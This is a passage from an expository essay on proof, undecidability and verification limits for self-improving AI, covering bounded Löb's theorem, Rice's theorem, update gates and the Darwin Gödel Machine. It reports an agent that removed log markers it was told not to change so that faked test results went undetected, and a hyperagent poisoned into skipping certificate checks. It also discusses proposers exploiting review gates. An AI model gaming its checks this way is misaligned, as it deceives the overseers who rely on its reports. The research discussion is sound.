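3. Step 2 relies only on FairBot's source code and works for every k. T can therefore prove "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true".
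4. This is the premise of Critch's theorem, with f(k) equal to k. So T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.
5. For large k, that proof is shorter than k characters. Each copy finds it and cooperates.

Critch proved that two different programs will also cooperate if each one cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, provided that their limits are high enough and allow extra characters for the length of the opponent's code. Earlier designs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so adding a comment to one program's code was enough to make both defect. FairBot is also safe from exploitation, because a sound theory contains no proof that an opponent will cooperate if it is going to defect.

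The same theorem can lead to a worse result. Consider a program that takes the seemingly reasonable precaution of defecting if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that this program defects against every opponent once its limit is high enough, contrary to a 2022 example by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell in which it cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. Suppose there is a short proof that the program will defect. Then "I cooperate" is provably false, so any statement of the form "if I cooperate, …" follows automatically, including the one the program is looking for. The program finds a proof of that statement and defects. A short proof that it defects would therefore make it defect, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem then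 implies that it does. The argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does.

### The cost of checking a proof

Critch's theorem does not fix how large E is, but Critch thought it reasonable to expect that, in practical systems, the work needed to check a proof would grow only in proportion to its length. Later research assumed this linear bound. In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues replaced the assumption with a proved bound for one theory, PA with two extra symbols for the actions "cooperate" and "defect". Their bound is a polynomial of degree 16, so doubling the length of a proof could multiply the work of checking it by as much as 65,536. They formalised their results in the proof checker Lean, including that FairBot, which they call DupocBot, cooperates with itself.

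The theorem still holds if checking a proof takes far more resources, because Löb's argument requires checking only very short proofs, whose length depends on the number of digits in k. As k grows, it eventually exceeds even the sixteenth power of that number.

But k may have to be very large before the theorem applies. Suppose, for illustration, that the argument had to check one proof with as many characters as k has binary digits, and that writing out the check took exactly the sixteenth power of that number of characters. The check would then fit within k characters only when k was above about 10³², which is far more text than all the world's computers could store. If the check grew only linearly with the proof's length, it would fit even for small k. The check may need far fewer characters than the proved bound allows, and neither paper gives a figure for the threshold. The theorem therefore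 applies to finite programs, but it doesn't settle what two FairBots would do on a particular computer.

### A limit on proofs at the dam

With a limit on proof length, Löb's theorem no longer prevents the agent at the dam from proving what it needs. Suppose the agent's successor considers only proofs of up to a million characters. The agent has to show that none of them proves that closing the gate is safe. There are finitely many candidates, so if T is consistent, T can prove this by checking them all.

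The length of the agent's own proof now matters. The agent cannot check every possible text of a million characters, so it needs a shorter proof. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that a proof in T that T has no contradiction of up to n characters must have at least n^ε characters, for some fixed ε above zero. According to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether about n characters are enough. If they are not, an agent with a limit of a million characters could not find the proof it needs to approve a successor with the same limit.

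Duclaux and colleagues use a small program to show that a failed proof search cannot always be confirmed by a proof within the same length limit. The program searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, which is impossible in a sound theory. So the search fails and the program defects, but no proof of k characters or fewer shows that it does.

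An agent could allow itself far longer proofs than it allows its successor, but people usually build a successor to search further than its predecessor. The agent might instead look for one argument that covers successors with any limit on proof length. It would then have to prove that T has no proof of a contradiction, however long, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

Pointing out that a system is finite therefore does little to settle whether the theorem applies to it. Someone has to prove the theorem again with the limit included, such as a maximum wavelength, a number of successors or a maximum number of characters. The new version may give a weak bound, as for magnetic layers, or nearly the original conclusion, as for FairBot.

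When a theorem relies on something infinite, one should ask what follows when the proof uses the real, finite limit instead, and how large a system must be before that conclusion applies.

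## Theorems about every program and claims about one system

No algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will ever do something harmful. But a developer needs an answer only about one system, or the updates to it, so the theorem doesn't imply that nobody can verify the safety of an advanced AI system, although several authors have concluded that it does. The theorem still matters in some cases, especially when one AI system writes programs and another has to check them.

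### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem is about properties of what a program computes, such as "prints 1 when given the input 0". A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property of this kind, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

The theorem follows from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts.

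Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program prints 1 on input 0. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, we could write a new program that ignores its own input, runs T on I, and then prints 1. The new program prints 1 exactly when T stops on I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Similar constructions work for other non-trivial properties.

The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. It is easy to check, for example, whether a program has fewer than 1,000 lines or contains a particular command. The theorem also allows a checker that answers correctly for many programs and returns "don't know" for the rest.

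### Whether a superintelligence is an arbitrary program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied this argument to AI. It considered a control system that lets a program run only if it will not harm people. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I and then does something harmful. Running T by itself harms nobody, so the new program is harmful exactly when T halts on I. A perfect checker for harm would therefore solve the halting problem.

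The argument then extends to superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any person, by assuming that such a machine can run any program on any input and has at least one harmful operation available. The Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is a stronger claim than this reasoning supports.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, accepts the mathematics but rejects the assumption. It points out that Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers routinely predict what particular programs will do. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing the ones they do. Designers could likewise build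 an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

The theorem can still apply to a single program. The software that runs Python code is one program, but it does whatever its input specifies, so predicting its behaviour on every input is as hard as predicting the behaviour of every Python program. If an AI agent with access to real equipment ran any code that strangers sent it, no algorithm could decide for every message whether the agent would do harm.

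Even then, a designer could block the harmful action instead of predicting it. At the dam from the earlier sections, a mechanical stop that keeps the gate from closing below setting 40 would work whatever program was in control. The stop works because the dangerous action is easy to identify. "Harming people" has no such simple description, but that difficulty would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

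Alfonseca and colleagues argued that verifying only restricted classes of programs would not work for a superintelligence, because a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change needs a language that can express any program and must take the state of the world as its input. This claim about engineering is weaker than the theorem. Engineers write most ordinary software in such languages, including software they have formally verified. Alfonseca and colleagues also conceded that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

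One of their examples has since turned out differently. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with a fixed number of states and an unlimited tape of symbols. A "busy beaver" is a machine that writes the most symbols of all the n-state machines that eventually stop. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every n. In 2021 even the five-state case was open, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did.

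*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the halting question for five-state Turing machines. Its proof, written in the proof assistant Coq, determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The longest run that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps. The general halting problem is still undecidable, and the methods have to become more complex without limit as the number of states grows. But the proof had to cover every five-state machine, including those that are hard to analyse, whereas an engineer can choose a design that is easy to analyse.

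### What finite evidence can establish

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines which rules about programs are hard to check, and why. In the paper's scenario, an AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper approves or rejects each one based on finite evidence that a machine can check. Each program must follow three rules: it must never perform a certain forbidden operation, its published output must not depend on a secret, and it must eventually answer every request.

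The gatekeeper can confirm any violation of the first rule by running the program until it performs the operation. But no system of checkable evidence can confirm compliance for every program that obeys the rule, because a program that has behaved well so far might perform the operation at the next step. For the other two rules, no such system can confirm compliance for every program that complies, or a violation for every program that doesn't. For example, a program that has left a request unanswered for a year might still answer it later.

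Pérez-Acle also describes a single program that nobody can currently certify. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture remains open. The difficulty doesn't come from Rice's theorem, because that theorem concerns methods that work for all programs and doesn't prevent someone from proving the conjecture.

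Most gatekeepers don't have to classify every program. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can do its job if a checkable list contains every program it has to accept and none it has to refuse. The list can omit safe but unusual programs. For example, the eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to the core of an operating system, accepts only those it can prove safe. Rule writers can also make compliance easier to confirm. If they require a program to publish a signed statement before it acts, a record of its first few steps can establish that it did so.

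### Systems built so that people can check them

Melo, Máximo and colleagues argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025) that developers should build safety into a system's design instead of verifying an arbitrary finished model. Developers would start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This produces an unlimited number of systems, each with a proof that it has the property.

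Halting is the simplest example. Each layer of a standard neural network performs a fixed number of operations such as additions and multiplications, so a network with finitely many layers always produces an output. If its inputs are L bits long, someone could in principle test all 2ᴸ of them, but even 100-bit inputs would require more than 10³⁰ tests.

Melo and colleagues also describe a less demanding method. A second program, the judge, checks each of the model's outputs, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a standard one that the judge accepts. Every output of the system therefore passes the judge, whatever the model does. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing a judge that captures what people want.

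A single run of a language model halts because developers limit the length of its output, but an agent that runs the model repeatedly might never stop. A judge that looks at one output at a time might also approve each step of a harmful plan. Melo and colleagues suggest a global counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. A halting system can still be misaligned, as they stress, but halting makes it possible in principle to determine whether it is.

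Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that their approach works only for one fixed system. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can list exactly the logical statements that hold in every finite structure, so restricting attention to finite machines doesn't produce a method that covers all of them. Gumbau Mezquita also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification to show that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether its safety will survive the next change. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly argues, from the theorems of Gödel and Turing, that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable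 ways.

The conclusion about lasting certificates is too strong. Suppose developers put Melo and colleagues' judge outside the part of the system that can rewrite itself. The model could then change its behaviour indefinitely, and every version's outputs would still pass the judge. Gumbau Mezquita counts such protective measures as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. If "general" means free to change in any way, no general system has a lasting certificate, but people might be satisfied with a system that is less general in this sense.

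### An update that defeats its gate

The question becomes more practical for self-improving systems, because the gate has to judge a stream of new programs. In the theorem of Moser and colleagues, the current agent prints 0 on a test input, and an update that prints 1 is an improvement. To build the update that defeats the gate, let f(e), for any program e, be a program that runs the gate on e and prints 0 if the gate accepts e and 1 if the gate rejects it. A computer can write f(e) by inserting the text of e into a template, and by Kleene's recursion theorem some program q behaves exactly like f(q).

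This update is good if rejected and bad if accepted. A more sophisticated score doesn't change this, because the argument requires only that the score depends on a program's behavior, not its code, and that at least two programs score differently.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their result about searching adds more. Suppose developers need a search procedure only to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains any. Moser and colleagues construct a list whose first proposal runs the search procedure, then prints 0 if the procedure chose that proposal and 1 otherwise. Every other proposal is a copy of the current agent. If the procedure chooses the first proposal, that proposal is no better than the current agent. If it chooses anything else or nothing, it has missed the first proposal, which is an improvement.

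Randomness can make a particular decision by the gate unpredictable, but it doesn't avoid the impossibility, because a computer can still calculate how likely the gate is to accept each update. Hiding the gate's code prevents a proposer from writing q, but q still exists. If the gate remembers past decisions, each state of its memory has a different q. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, because it is not an algorithm.

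### Time limits and falling scores

Developers can recover the guarantee for a time-limited score by capping the number of candidates and the time spent generating and running each one. The caps can vary from case to case, provided the gate can calculate them in advance.

The self-referential update now fails because it is too slow. If each candidate may run for at most 1,000 steps, q cannot finish in time, because it must run the gate before it prints anything, and the gate itself runs candidates for up to 1,000 steps each. It therefore scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it.

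However, the time-limited score may not be what the developers care about. Moser and colleagues give an example with a number k of updates and 2k tasks. When k is 3, there are six tasks. The measured score counts the tasks an agent completes within the time limit, and the true score counts all the tasks it completes eventually:

| Version | Completed in time | Completed late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
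|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and ruins another. The gate accepts all three updates, which is correct by the gate's own measure. None of the programs refers to itself or to the gate.

Moser and colleagues chose these programs to make a point, so the example doesn't indicate how often such a decline would happen. But it applies to ordinary finite systems, which makes it more relevant to current practice than the impossibility theorem. Developers could detect this decline by occasionally testing with a longer time limit. Nobody knows how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

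### Gates that require proof

Another way to restrict the gate is to have it accept only updates that come with a valid proof of improvement, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. If the proof system is sound, such a gate always either accepts or rejects an update, and it never accepts a bad one. But Moser and colleagues show that the gate must also reject infinitely many real improvements.

In the model, an agent that runs forever on the test input scores 0, and no sound proof system can prove this about every such agent. If the current agent runs forever and nobody can prove it, nobody can prove that a replacement is better. But when the current agent visibly prints 0, a record of a new program printing 1 proves that the new program is better, so a gate that requires proof could accept every improvement that came with such a record. The limitation would be more serious for a realistic goal,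 such as answering every possible question correctly, because a record of finitely many answers cannot prove that an agent meets it.

### Proposers that can predict the gate

Moser and colleagues argue that this worst case could arise in practice, because a capable proposer might learn to predict the gate by asking it questions, observing which updates it accepts, or reading its comments. They have in mind research systems in which one AI model writes code and another reviews it.

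Pérez-Acle's simulations support both sides. Of 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but running each for 128 steps missed none. Pérez-Acle then tested eight gatekeepers against programs written specifically to defeat them, with time budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the gatekeeper that ran the program for the entire budget was ever right.

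Pérez-Acle also proves more generally that, for any time limit, a checker that is always right must spend roughly the whole limit on some program, because a program that gets the checker's verdict about itself early still has time to do the opposite. An AI reviewer that reads code therefore cannot be both infallible and much faster than running the code in isolation.

The updates from a trained AI model are neither random programs nor deliberate counterexamples, but if training or selection favours whatever the gate accepts, the model will tend to produce updates that the gate wrongly accepts. A low error rate on ordinary updates is then weak evidence that the gate is reliable. To that extent, Moser and colleagues are right to worry about the worst case.

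The theorem is less alarming because developers can choose which kind of mistake the gate makes. A gate that rejects every update it can't verify will reject q, which does no real harm. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a proposer can get a harmful update past such a gate. The danger is greater with test suites and learned reviewers, which accept updates on incomplete evidence. A proposer can exploit their gaps without any self-reference, and measuring how often this happens requires experiments.

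### Learned classifiers as gates

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) uses probability instead of self-reference to derive a limit on gates that learn to tell safe updates from unsafe ones. At each step, the gate has some chance δ of accepting an unsafe update and some chance of accepting a safe one. Over an endless series of updates, the chances of accepting unsafe updates should have a finite sum so that risk stays bounded, while the chances of accepting safe ones should have an infinite sum so that the system keeps improving.

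The main assumption is that safe and unsafe updates overlap, meaning that for any safe update the gate might receive, it might also receive an unsafe one that looks the same. Under this assumption, the chance of accepting a safe update is at most C × δᵝ, where C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. Reducing the risk therefore also lets fewer improvements through. If δ shrinks in proportion to 1/nᵖ for some p greater than 1, and the overlap meets a further technical condition, the second total is also finite, so the gate eventually stops accepting improvements.

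The limit is easier to see with a fixed number of updates. Suppose the gate gives each update a safety score, and the scores of safe and unsafe updates follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If the gate screens a million updates with a total risk of 1, its chance of accepting an unsafe update can be only one in a million. The threshold must then be about 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score, which is 3.75 above the average safe score. Only about 87 in a million safe updates score that high, whereas a gate that accepted half the safe updates and no unsafe ones would accept 500,000 in a million.

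Scrivens constructs a gate that avoids the limit. It requires a system known to be safe by some margin, and a bound on how much changing the system's parameters can alter its behaviour. The gate accepts an update only if it is too small to use up the margin. In a test on the small language model GPT-2, with 147,456 adjustable parameters, all 50 sampled updates within the permitted distance were safe. Of 100 updates outside it, 92 were also safe, which suggests that the gate was very cautious. "Safe" here meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. Scrivens also estimated the bound from samples instead of proving it.

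Scrivens presents this as a fundamental difference between classifying updates and verifying them. But the new gate succeeds because it identifies a region with no unsafe updates, where the overlap assumption is false. A learned classifier with distance from the safe system as an input could succeed in the same way. The theorem limits any gate, learned or not, whose information never fully separates safe updates from unsafe ones.

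Scrivens lists other cases the result doesn't cover. Developers might restrict updates in advance to a region they have already verified, or choose them from a finite set. They might also keep the system so far from danger that it needs no gate. For a hundred updates or fewer, a classifier may accept enough improvements to be useful. The infinite version also fails for some schedules in which the risk shrinks more slowly, though the limit for a fixed number of updates still applies.

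### Whether human-level learning is intractable

A theorem about learning from data raises the same question of scope. In 2024 van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argued in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could handle large cases. They concluded that any AI systems people build in the near future will be "at best decoys".

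The argument concerns an idealised engineer who can draw as many examples as needed from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program, within a length limit, that picks suitable behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. This low standard makes the claimed impossibility more striking.

To prove it, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which is intractable under standard assumptions. The solver receives example inputs labelled 0 or 1 and a guarantee that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to decide which is true. An efficient method for the engineer's problem would also solve this one, because it would find a program that beats guessing whenever a perfect program exists.

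Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the distribution D changes meaning during the argument. At first it describes human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method learns from every such distribution, which researchers had known in general terms since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

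Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would even apply to learning whether a picture is brighter than average grey.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a reliable lower bound on the real difficulty, because they gave their engineer idealised conditions. Guerzhoy answers that they made the problem easier in some ways, but that requiring a method to work for any distribution makes it harder. Human behaviour has a lot of structure; people's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A learning method can also suit one kind of data, as convolutional neural networks suit images.

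One might repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption methods designed to produce unpredictable results. Human behaviour would then include data that no efficient method can learn from. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they use pen and paper, the data might include their intermediate steps, which would make learning easier. And if someone leaves a secret encryption key out of the data, obviously no method will predict the encrypted messages, but this has little bearing on whether AI can match human thinking.

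Guerzhoy's objection to the proof is correct, and it doesn't depend on how capable AI systems have become. But as Guerzhoy acknowledges, it doesn't show that learning human-level cognition is tractable. Proving that it is intractable would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

When a theorem shows that no method works for every program or every set of data, its relevance to a particular system depends on which programs or data that system will have to handle, and on whether its designers could exclude the hard cases without losing what they wanted the system to do.

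## Closed systems and systems corrected from outside

The Löbian obstacle concerns an agent that must settle everything in advance from its own axioms, with nobody outside to correct it. Few real AI systems work like that, since users and engineers test and correct them all the time. Time crystals show how much outside influence can matter. A theorem in physics rules them out in closed systems at equilibrium, but in 2016 two laboratories made a version of them by driving a system from outside.

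### The theorem against time crystals

In an ordinary crystal, atoms form a repeating pattern in space, although the laws of physics are the same everywhere. In *Quantum Time Crystals* (2012), the physicist Frank Wilczek asked whether a pattern could form in time in the same way. A time crystal would keep moving in a regular rhythm even at its lowest possible energy, with no energy supplied from outside. Wilczek acknowledged that this was "perilously close" to a perpetual motion machine.

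He started from a superconducting ring with a magnetic field through it, which can carry a current forever in its lowest-energy state. A steady current looks the same at every moment, so it doesn't keep time. But if the particles attracted one another and gathered into a lump, the lump would pass any given point on the ring at regular intervals.

Bruno proved in *Impossibility of Spontaneously Rotating Time Crystals* (2013) that a broad class of systems cannot rotate spontaneously in equilibrium. According to *A Brief History of Time Crystals* (2019), he also showed that the true lowest-energy state of Wilczek's own model is not a time crystal. Watanabe and Oshikawa then proved a more general result in *Absence of Quantum Time Crystals* (2014, journal publication 2015).

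Watanabe and Oshikawa first had to define a time crystal. In equilibrium, the average value of any quantity is constant by definition, but this doesn't rule out time crystals, because a similar argument would rule out ordinary crystals. The average density of an ordinary crystal in its exact lowest-energy state is the same everywhere in its box. It is still a crystal because you can work out from the position of one atom where to find atoms far away. Watanabe and Oshikawa therefore defined a time crystal by its correlations. From the state of one part now, you must be able to predict which point of the cycle a distant part will have reached at a later time.

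Take a system-wide total, such as the total magnetisation. Let f(t) be the correlation between its value now and its value after a time t, divided by the square of the system's volume V. In a time crystal, f(t) would rise and fall however large the system was. For lowest-energy states, Watanabe and Oshikawa proved instead that

|f(t) − f(0)| ≤ Ct/V

where C does not depend on t or V. Each part of the system affects only its neighbours, so before the division the correlation changes at a rate at most proportional to V. Dividing by V² leaves 1/V. Making the system a thousand times larger makes the limit on the change a thousand times smaller, and in an infinite system f(t) does not change at all.

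The proof requires interactions that weaken with distance. *Bounds in Nonequilibrium Quantum Dynamics* (2022) notes that the theorem does not apply if a system's energy can depend on many distant particles at once.

A second theorem by Watanabe and Oshikawa covers equilibrium at any temperature, but *A Brief History of Time Crystals* identifies an error in its proof. One step is valid only if oscillations die out quickly enough, which is close to what the theorem is supposed to show. The conclusion is probably still right, because regular oscillations in large systems generally die out as the systems approach equilibrium. Even a frictionless pendulum would gradually pass its energy to the vibrations of its own atoms, until it hung almost still and slightly warmer. *Nonexistence of spontaneous symmetry breakdown of time-translation symmetry on general quantum systems* (2022) rules out time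 crystals in equilibrium by a different method that doesn't cover every quantum model.

### Rhythms under an outside drive

Neither theorem covers a system driven from outside. If lasers drive a discrete time crystal in a cycle that repeats every T seconds, its response repeats every 2T or 3T seconds rather than the expected T, and it keeps that period even when the drive is slightly imperfect. *Discrete time crystals* (2016) presented a simple model of this and proposed testing it with a chain of trapped ions.

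Zhang, Hess and colleagues (2016), in *Observation of a Discrete Time Crystal*, carried out such a test with ten ytterbium ions. In each cycle, lasers flipped the spins of all the ions, let the spins interact, and then exposed each one to a different random field. Perfect flips would return the spins to their starting direction every two cycles, which would be unremarkable, so the team made each flip 3% too small. That error adds up to a quarter-turn after about 17 flips. The spins drifted away from the two-cycle rhythm when they didn't interact, but locked to it when they did. When the flips were 11% too small, the rhythm broke down.

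*Observation of discrete time-crystalline order in a disordered dipolar many-body system* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2016) reports the same effect in about a million spins in a diamond at room temperature. The team's microwave pulses turned the spins 3.4% too far. The two-cycle rhythm vanished when the spins had 92 nanoseconds to interact in each cycle and returned when they had 989. The other spins' influence on each spin reverses every cycle, which can compensate for the pulse error. The team also produced a three-cycle rhythm that survived errors as large as 17%.

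An outside drive alone does not sustain order, because a driven system normally absorbs energy until it is so hot that all order disappears. In the ion experiment, the random fields prevented this. Choi and colleagues could not fully explain why the order in their diamond lasted so long, but suggested that the spins might approach equilibrium unusually slowly.

These experiments do not contradict the theorem. Watanabe and Oshikawa had pointed out that it allows oscillations outside equilibrium, though they considered these too familiar to be called "time crystals". The experiments did not achieve Wilczek's original goal either, and according to *A Decade of Time Crystals* (2022), nobody yet knew how to do so. If the lasers and their power supply count as part of the system, the system is closed again, and its oscillations will stop when the power runs out.

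### The Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), a design for self-modifying AI, can observe the world, but it decides whether to rewrite itself by reasoning from its own axioms. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that the machine must first prove that the rewrite would increase its expected utility.

Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine. Besides the Löbian obstacle, there is the more ordinary difficulty of proving that a change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent. A tool for running tests should help the agent, but depending on how the language model that operates it was trained, the tool might instead lead the model to make mistakes. Nobody can prove in advance which will happen.

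Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced proof with experiment. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) edits the code around a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and leaves the model itself unchanged. It starts with one simple coding agent and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
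2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code to make a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On the main benchmark, the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
4. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench, which consists of problems from real software projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

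Selection inflated some of these scores, as is normal when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores. The best Polyglot agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% of the full benchmark. Most of the gain was still real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, which had played no part in its development. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks it was tested on, compared with 19% for the original agent using the same model.

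Without the archive, the DGM always modified its latest version, and one bad change made later improvements harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule requiring improvement at every step would have rejected them.

The DGM can keep such agents because agents in the archive can only take part in further experiments. Every agent ran in a sandbox with a time limit and restricted network access, and the researchers monitored the changes and could trace each one. The agents could not alter the archive's rules or the method for choosing parents. No agent had to prove anything about its successor, so Löb's theorem was not an obstacle. But anyone who wants to use the final agent for real work still has to decide whether to trust it.

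### An agent that removed the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also used the DGM to try to correct a fault in the language model, Claude. When its input was very long, Claude sometimes wrote that a test had passed when it had not run one. To detect this, they made the software add special markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points.

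One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers, which it had been told not to change. The model could still invent test results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, partly by deleting invented tool calls from the model's output.

The researchers hid the scoring program from the agents, and found that cheating was more common when they didn't hide it. But the program relied on logs produced by code that the agents could edit, so the check was only partly outside the system. The archive was more secure, and its record of the change shows exactly what the agent did.

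### Agents that rewrite the improvement procedure

Later systems search differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, so an agent with a mediocre score can be valuable if its descendants do well.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) went furthest in letting a system change itself. In the DGM, a fixed procedure written by the researchers turned test logs into instructions for the next change. A second system could improve that procedure, but then something would have to improve the second system, and so on. Hyperagents avoid this regress by combining the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes into one program that can edit all of itself.

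Hyperagents improved about as much as the DGM on Polyglot, although their designers had not tailored them to coding. They did significantly better than earlier self-improving systems at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots. They also added persistent memory and performance tracking to themselves. After evolving on paper review and robotics, they were better at producing agents that grade solutions to olympiad-level maths problems. Nearly all of this gain came from the improved procedure for making changes.

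Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not show that such improvement can continue without limit or speed itself up. The language models, tasks and evaluation method all stayed fixed, so even a program that could rewrite all of its own code depended on tests it could not change.

Outside input can also do harm. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno planted misleading tasks in a hyperagent's benchmark. The tasks involved websites whose security certificates no outside authority had confirmed. The hyperagent gave itself a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction, so they wrote insecure code for harmless tasks even after further evolution on a clean benchmark.

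### How much evidence a change needs

If tests replace proofs, developers have to decide how much testing justifies a change. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this question for systems like the DGM, which keep the language model fixed and change the software around it. They worry that a change that fixes some failures may make the agent fail tasks it used to get right.

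Suppose an agent fails 30% of its users' tasks, and each task earns a reward between 0 and 1. A proposed change raises the average reward on the failed tasks by 0.2, which adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the overall average. On the other 70%, rewards rise or fall by 0.05 on average. Even if they all fell, the overall average would lose only 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, so the agent improves by at least 0.025. If those rewards rose or fell by 0.1 on average, the possible loss would be 0.07, which exceeds the 0.06 gain, and improvement would no longer be guaranteed.

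Cai and colleagues turn this into a rule for accepting changes. Developers estimate both effects on a sample of user tasks, allow for error in the estimates, and accept the change only if the guaranteed gain is still positive. The risks of a wrong decision add up over many updates, so developers have to keep the total risk small.

The rule also blocks all further changes once the agent's average reward is high enough. Suppose the agent now fails only 10% of tasks, the rule allows an average change of 0.05 on the rest, and estimation errors add up to 0.02. Then no change can pass, however good, once the average reward reaches 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.935. Developers can get past this limit by measuring how much each change actually loses on the other tasks, instead of assuming the worst. But the remaining gains shrink, and with ordinary random sampling, detecting a gain half as large takes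 about four times as many tasks. The amount of testing required limits trust here, and Gödel's and Löb's theorems play no part.

The guarantee also depends on the rewards measuring what users want and on the agent behaving the same way in tests as in use. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of assurance for agents that learn from feedback. The proof checker Lean verified all thirteen of the paper's results, which confirms that they follow from its assumptions. One of these assumptions rules out certain kinds of bias in the feedback, and Lean cannot check whether a particular agent's feedback has such a bias.

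### When a system helps to build its own checks

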